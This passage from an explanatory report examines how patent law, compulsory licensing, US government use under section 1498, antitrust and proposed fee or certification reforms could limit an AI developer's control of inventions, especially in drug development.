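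The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2645* (2025) created a compulsory licence valid across the EU. It has been in force since 19 January 2026, according to Chambers' *New EU regulation on compulsory licenses in crisis or emergency situations*. National licences apply only within one country, so they work poorly when companies in several countries each make part of a product. The EU licence can also cover published applications as well as granted patents, which would help against a developer with thousands of applications pending. But the European Commission can grant one only as a last resort, during an emergency that the EU has formally declared, and it can't make the owner reveal trade secrets. A developer that merely charged too much for a medicine would face only national licences, which every member state's law allows.

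### Use by the US government

The United States has no general compulsory licensing law for patents, but the federal government can use any US patent without the owner's permission. Under section 1498 of the U.S. Code, *Patent and copyright cases*, the owner can't get an injunction and can only sue the government for "reasonable and entire compensation". The same limits apply when a contractor uses the invention "for the Government" and with its authorisation or consent.

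A dispute over COVID-19 vaccines is now testing how far this power extends. Arbutus and Genevant sued Moderna in 2022 over the fatty particles that carry the vaccine's genetic material into cells. Moderna had sold the government about 500 million doses for $8.2 billion, under a contract that authorised it to use any US patent. Moderna argued that the patent owners should therefore sue the government instead.

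In *Arbutus Biopharma Corporation v. Moderna, Inc*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware agreed that the government had authorised the use, but held that most of the doses were not "for the Government" because they went to the public. Only doses for the government's own employees qualified. The judge relied on a 1992 decision that splints and casts for patients in government health programmes benefited the patients, not the government.

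Moderna settled in March 2026 for $950 million and will owe another $1.3 billion if it loses its appeal on section 1498, according to IPWatchdog's *Moderna Settles with Genevant and Arbutus, Ending LNP Patent Dispute* (2026). At the appeal hearing in November, one judge repeatedly asked why the vaccine effort was not for the government, according to Law360's *In Moderna Row, Fed. Circ. Mulls What's 'For The Government'*. The court doesn't appear to have ruled by early December.

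If Moderna loses, the government could still use an AI developer's patents for its armed forces and offices, but probably not to supply a cheap medicine to the public. If Moderna wins, the government could bypass almost any US patent on a product it was willing to buy, though taxpayers would have to compensate the owner.

### Antitrust law and the duty to license

US antitrust law forbids monopolisation, which means gaining or keeping monopoly power in a market by excluding rivals unfairly rather than by offering a better product. Courts don't presume that a patent gives its owner market power.

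Refusing to license a patent is rarely enough to violate US antitrust law. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court held that companies generally have no duty to help their rivals. The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which the owner of three ski areas ended a profitable joint ticket with its only local competitor and refused to sell it lift tickets even at full price. A developer that had never licensed its patents would therefore be safer than one that licensed them and then stopped. The Federal Circuit's 2000 ruling on refusals to license gives patent owners even more freedom to refuse than other companies have.

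Fraud is a more promising ground for an antitrust case. Under *Walker Process v. Food Machinery* (1965), enforcing a patent that the owner obtained by deliberately deceiving the patent office can be unlawful monopolisation. In 2016 the Federal Circuit upheld an award of about $26 million against 3M for this kind of fraud, after 3M sued a small competitor, TransWeb, over respirator filters. A developer that knowingly named employees as the inventors of things they hadn't conceived could face a similar claim if the patents also gave it monopoly power.

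Antitrust agencies may have reasons other than patents to investigate an AI developer. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) identifies four chokepoints in the industry: computing resources, data, access to models, and distribution. A case about any of these could still end with an order to license patents, as the cases against AT&T and Xerox did.

European law imposes a stronger duty. Article 102 of the EU treaty forbids a company to abuse a dominant position, and three cases set out when a refusal to license is an abuse:

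- **Magill (1995).** Irish and British broadcasters wouldn't license their programme listings to a company that wanted to publish a combined weekly television guide. The Court of Justice ordered them to, because viewers wanted the guide and nobody could produce it without the listings.
- **IMS Health (2004).** The company owned a map that divided Germany into 1,860 areas for reporting drug sales. The court held that a refusal is abusive if the material is indispensable, the refusal blocks a new product that customers want, it has no objective justification, and it excludes all competition in a secondary market.
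- **Microsoft (2007).** Microsoft had withheld information that rival servers needed to work with Windows. The EU's General Court accepted that holding back technical development could be enough, even if nobody could point to a specific new product.

Suppose a developer patented a much cheaper way of making protein drugs. In Europe, a company that needed the process to make a different drug would have a reasonable case for a licence if no other process would do. Its case would be weak if it wanted to copy the developer's own drug, because a copy isn't a new product. The Court of Justice relaxed the indispensability requirement in February 2025, in a case about Google's refusal to support another company's app on Android Auto. But that ruling concerned a platform Google built for other companies to use, so it may not help someone who wants a patent licence.

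European cases can also take many years. Sun Microsystems complained about Microsoft in 1998, the Commission decided against Microsoft in 2004, and the General Court upheld the decision in 2007. By then, nearly half the life of a patent filed in 1998 would have passed.

### Reviewing patent purchases

Competition authorities can also stop a developer from buying a patent monopoly. In the United States they can use the law on acquisitions that Capital One invoked against Intellectual Ventures. In November 2010 a group that included Microsoft, Apple and Oracle agreed to buy 882 patents from the software company Novell. The Justice Department worried that the buyers would use the patents against open-source software such as Linux. Microsoft had to give up its share and accept a licence instead, and the others took their patents subject to open-source licences.

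This power has two gaps. In 1981 an appeals court ruled for Xerox in SCM's lawsuit because Xerox had acquired the key patents years before there was a market for plain-paper copiers. A developer that bought patents on a technology before anyone sold it could make the same argument. More importantly, merger review generally doesn't apply to patents on a company's own inventions, which would make up most of an AI developer's portfolio.

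### Certified invention machines

De Rassenfosse and colleagues suggest several reforms aimed at automated invention. The most radical would let an applicant submit an AI system to the patent office for certification. If examiners found that the system reliably produced new and non-obvious inventions, the office would presume its later inventions were valid and grant patents on them. Examiners would recheck the system regularly and might examine a random sample of its inventions.

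In return, these patents could expire sooner or oblige their owners to license them on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. Applicants who wanted a stronger patent could still send any invention through ordinary examination, which would be slower. Britain and Germany already offer a similar bargain by halving renewal fees for patent owners who agree to license anyone who asks.

However, a developer would send its best inventions through the ordinary route and everything else through the fast one, so it would keep its strongest patents and acquire many more weak ones. De Rassenfosse and colleagues admit that certification alone would probably make patent thickets and large portfolios worse.

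A drug company would have little use for the fast route. If a certified patent lasted ten years and the drug took ten years to reach patients, the patent would expire just as sales began.

Shorter patents might also violate TRIPS. Because TRIPS requires only that a twenty-year term be "available", a government could argue that it complies as long as applicants can get that term through ordinary examination. Canada similarly argued in 2000 that applicants could get twenty years of protection under its old rules by managing the timing of their applications. The WTO's Appellate Body rejected that argument because the full term has to be available as a matter of right. A country that kept ordinary examination open to every applicant would have a much better case than Canada did.

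### Fees that rise with the portfolio

De Rassenfosse and colleagues also suggest charging higher application fees to companies that own more patents. Suppose each new patent carried a surcharge of $1 for every patent the company already owned. A company that built up *N* patents would pay about *N*²/2 dollars in total. If it split them equally among *k* separate companies, the total would fall to about *N*²/(2*k*) dollars.

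| Patents | Surcharge on the next one | Total, one owner | Total, split among 100 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1,000 | $0.5 million | $5,000 |
| 10,000 | $10,000 | $50 million | $0.5 million |
| 100,000 | $100,000 | $5 billion | $50 million |

The surcharge would barely affect most companies, but it would make very large portfolios expensive. The obvious way to avoid it would be to spread patents across shell companies, and Intellectual Ventures had more than 1,200 of them. The patent office would therefore have to count all patents under common control together and penalise owners who hid the connection. US rules already count a company's affiliates when deciding whether it qualifies for a small-business discount.

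This fee seems more practical than the other reforms because nobody has to decide whether an AI made the invention. It would also do little harm to drug development, where an extra $100,000 is tiny compared with the cost of trials. TRIPS forbids discrimination by field of technology, place of invention and place of production, but not by the size of the owner's portfolio. However, companies such as Samsung that built large portfolios with human researchers would also have to pay the fee. A developer could still afford the few patents that mattered most, so the fee would do more to limit patent thickets than to limit control of a single essential process.

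In July 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that US Commerce Department officials were discussing a different charge, an annual fee of 1–5% of a patent's value. This fee would fall on valuable patents rather than large portfolios, and someone would have to estimate what each patent was worth. The current fee schedule contains no such charge.

### Disclosure

De Rassenfosse and colleagues want applicants to disclose how much AI contributed to an invention. Governments would then learn how many AI-generated inventions companies were patenting and who owned them, though disclosure by itself wouldn't limit anyone's patents.

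Applicants would have a strong reason to understate the AI's role, because an honest answer could show that no human conceived the invention. So the rule would need penalties for false answers, and probably a duty to keep the model's logs. Complying would cost drug developers very little. TRIPS doesn't mention this kind of disclosure, but it allows reasonable formalities, and a 2024 treaty already provides for applicants to disclose the origin of genetic resources they use.

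### Refusing patents, or creating a different right

A government could refuse to patent AI-generated inventions. US law already does this in principle by requiring a human inventor, but applicants can usually satisfy the patent office by naming one. An explicit ban would give them more reason to do so. When the US patent office began giving business-method applications an extra review in 2000, applicants rewrote theirs to fall into another category, according to research that de Rassenfosse and colleagues cite.

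It is unclear whether TRIPS would allow a country to ban patents on AI-generated inventions. The agreement requires patents for "any inventions" that meet the usual tests, but it doesn't define "invention", so a country could argue that the word excludes anything no human conceived.

*Patentability of Synthetic Creativity* (Wang, 2025) argues that either granting or refusing patents on AI-generated inventions can be justified, and that AI regulation should take over part of patent law's role. Relying on regulation may be sensible for other purposes, but it wouldn't do much about concentration, because the largest developers can afford to comply more easily than their smaller rivals.

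A ban would do the most harm in medicine. Without a patent, a company that paid for trials might see a competitor copy the drug as soon as it was approved. But the United States also protects trial data. Competitors can't use the original company's data to win approval for a copy until five years after a new small-molecule drug is approved, or twelve years for a biological drug such as a designed protein. This protection doesn't depend on who invented the drug. It is less useful for lock-in than a patent, because a rival that runs its own trials can enter the market at any time.

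Other scholars propose a separate right for AI-generated inventions, perhaps shorter or narrower than a patent. TRIPS might permit this if the right wasn't a patent. De Rassenfosse and colleagues are sceptical, because a company might decide whether to hire pharmacologists or buy an AI system based on which right it would get. Other industries would also ask for special treatment. Applicants could also avoid the weaker right by claiming that a person made the invention. For drugs, the right would have to start when regulators approved the product, or it might expire during clinical trials.

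De Rassenfosse and colleagues also raise the possibility that governments could auction the exclusive right to develop each drug compound, as they auction radio frequencies. This would apply if AI had made every potentially useful compound known or easy to find. Nobody could then claim to have invented a new drug, but somebody would still have to pay to test it.

TRIPS would be less of an obstacle here, because publicly known compounds would not be new enough to patent. A developer could avoid the auction only by patenting compounds that no one else had found. But the richest bidder could win many auctions, so governments would need to limit how many rights one company could hold and take them back from winners that didn't run the trials.

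### Where patents stop

Some countries have given patent owners much less protection than others. India didn't grant patents on medicines themselves between 1972 and 2005, and built a large generic drug industry in that time. The world's poorest countries don't have to protect drug patents until 2033. A government may also refuse to protect existing patents. In March 2022, Russia set the compensation for government-authorised use of a patent at zero if the owner came from a country it considered "unfriendly".

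The WTO can't do much about a determined refusal. Only governments can bring cases there. Its Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019, so a country that loses can often block the ruling by appealing. Some WTO members have agreed to use arbitration instead. In July 2025, arbitrators ruled for the EU against China over Chinese court orders that stopped patent owners from suing abroad.

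These countries offer rivals only a partial escape, because a product made legally in one country still infringes if someone sells it in another where a patent is in force. The United States accounts for more than 40% of world spending on medicines, so a rival that couldn't sell there would lose much of its potential income.

Research methods are easier to move abroad. US law restricts imports of products made by a patented process, but in *Bayer v. Housey* (2003), a case about patented drug-screening methods, the Federal Circuit held that information isn't such a product. A rival could therefore use a discovery method patented in the United States in a country where it isn't patented, then send the results back. If the developer had a US patent on the resulting drug, though, the rival still couldn't sell it in the United States.

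### Could a rich developer shape the law?

A developer with enough money might get the law changed in its favour. De Rassenfosse and colleagues point out that the companies seeking special treatment have much more at stake than anyone who might defend the public interest. In 1986, for example, the heads of Pfizer and IBM helped form a group of American companies that successfully lobbied to include intellectual property in the world trade negotiations that produced TRIPS.

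But patent owners haven't won consistently. *Patent Law's Short-Lived Era of Normalcy* (2026) describes how US policy strengthened patents in the 1980s and 1990s, then weakened them in the 2000s and early 2010s. One reason is that large companies are often on both sides of patent disputes. The National Association of Manufacturers, many of whose members own patents, joined patent lawyers in backing Moderna's appeal, according to Law360's *AIPLA, NAM Rally Behind Moderna's Fight Over Vax Patents*.

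If one AI developer's patents threatened other industries, the developer would probably face opposition from rival developers, drug companies, insurers and foreign governments at the same time. But it might be able to split this coalition by offering cross-licences to its most powerful opponents, leaving smaller companies to fight without their help.

The developer could also try to outlast its opponents in court. Whether that works depends on what they can do in the meantime. A rival that won't build a factory until it has a licence loses every year that the case takes. But if a rival is already selling its product and there is no injunction against it, it can keep selling while the patent gets closer to expiry.

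Companies can also punish governments directly. In 2007, Abbott withdrew its applications to sell seven new medicines in Thailand after the government issued compulsory licences for several drugs, including one of Abbott's. An AI developer could threaten to withdraw its models, and that threat might matter more if the country's hospitals, banks and ministries depended on them.

The developer's own government might take its side too. In 2016 Colombia was considering a compulsory licence for the leukaemia drug imatinib, which the Swiss company Novartis sold. In leaked letters, Colombia's embassy in Washington warned that the licence could endanger US funding for the country's peace process. Colombia cut the drug's price but didn't issue the licence. A large economy such as China or the EU would be much harder to pressure.

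A government that wanted to help its national champion could enforce the champion's patents vigorously while refusing to bring antitrust cases against it. It could also use section 1498 to help the champion, by hiring it as a contractor and authorising it to use its rivals' patents. The rivals would get compensation, but they couldn't stop the work.
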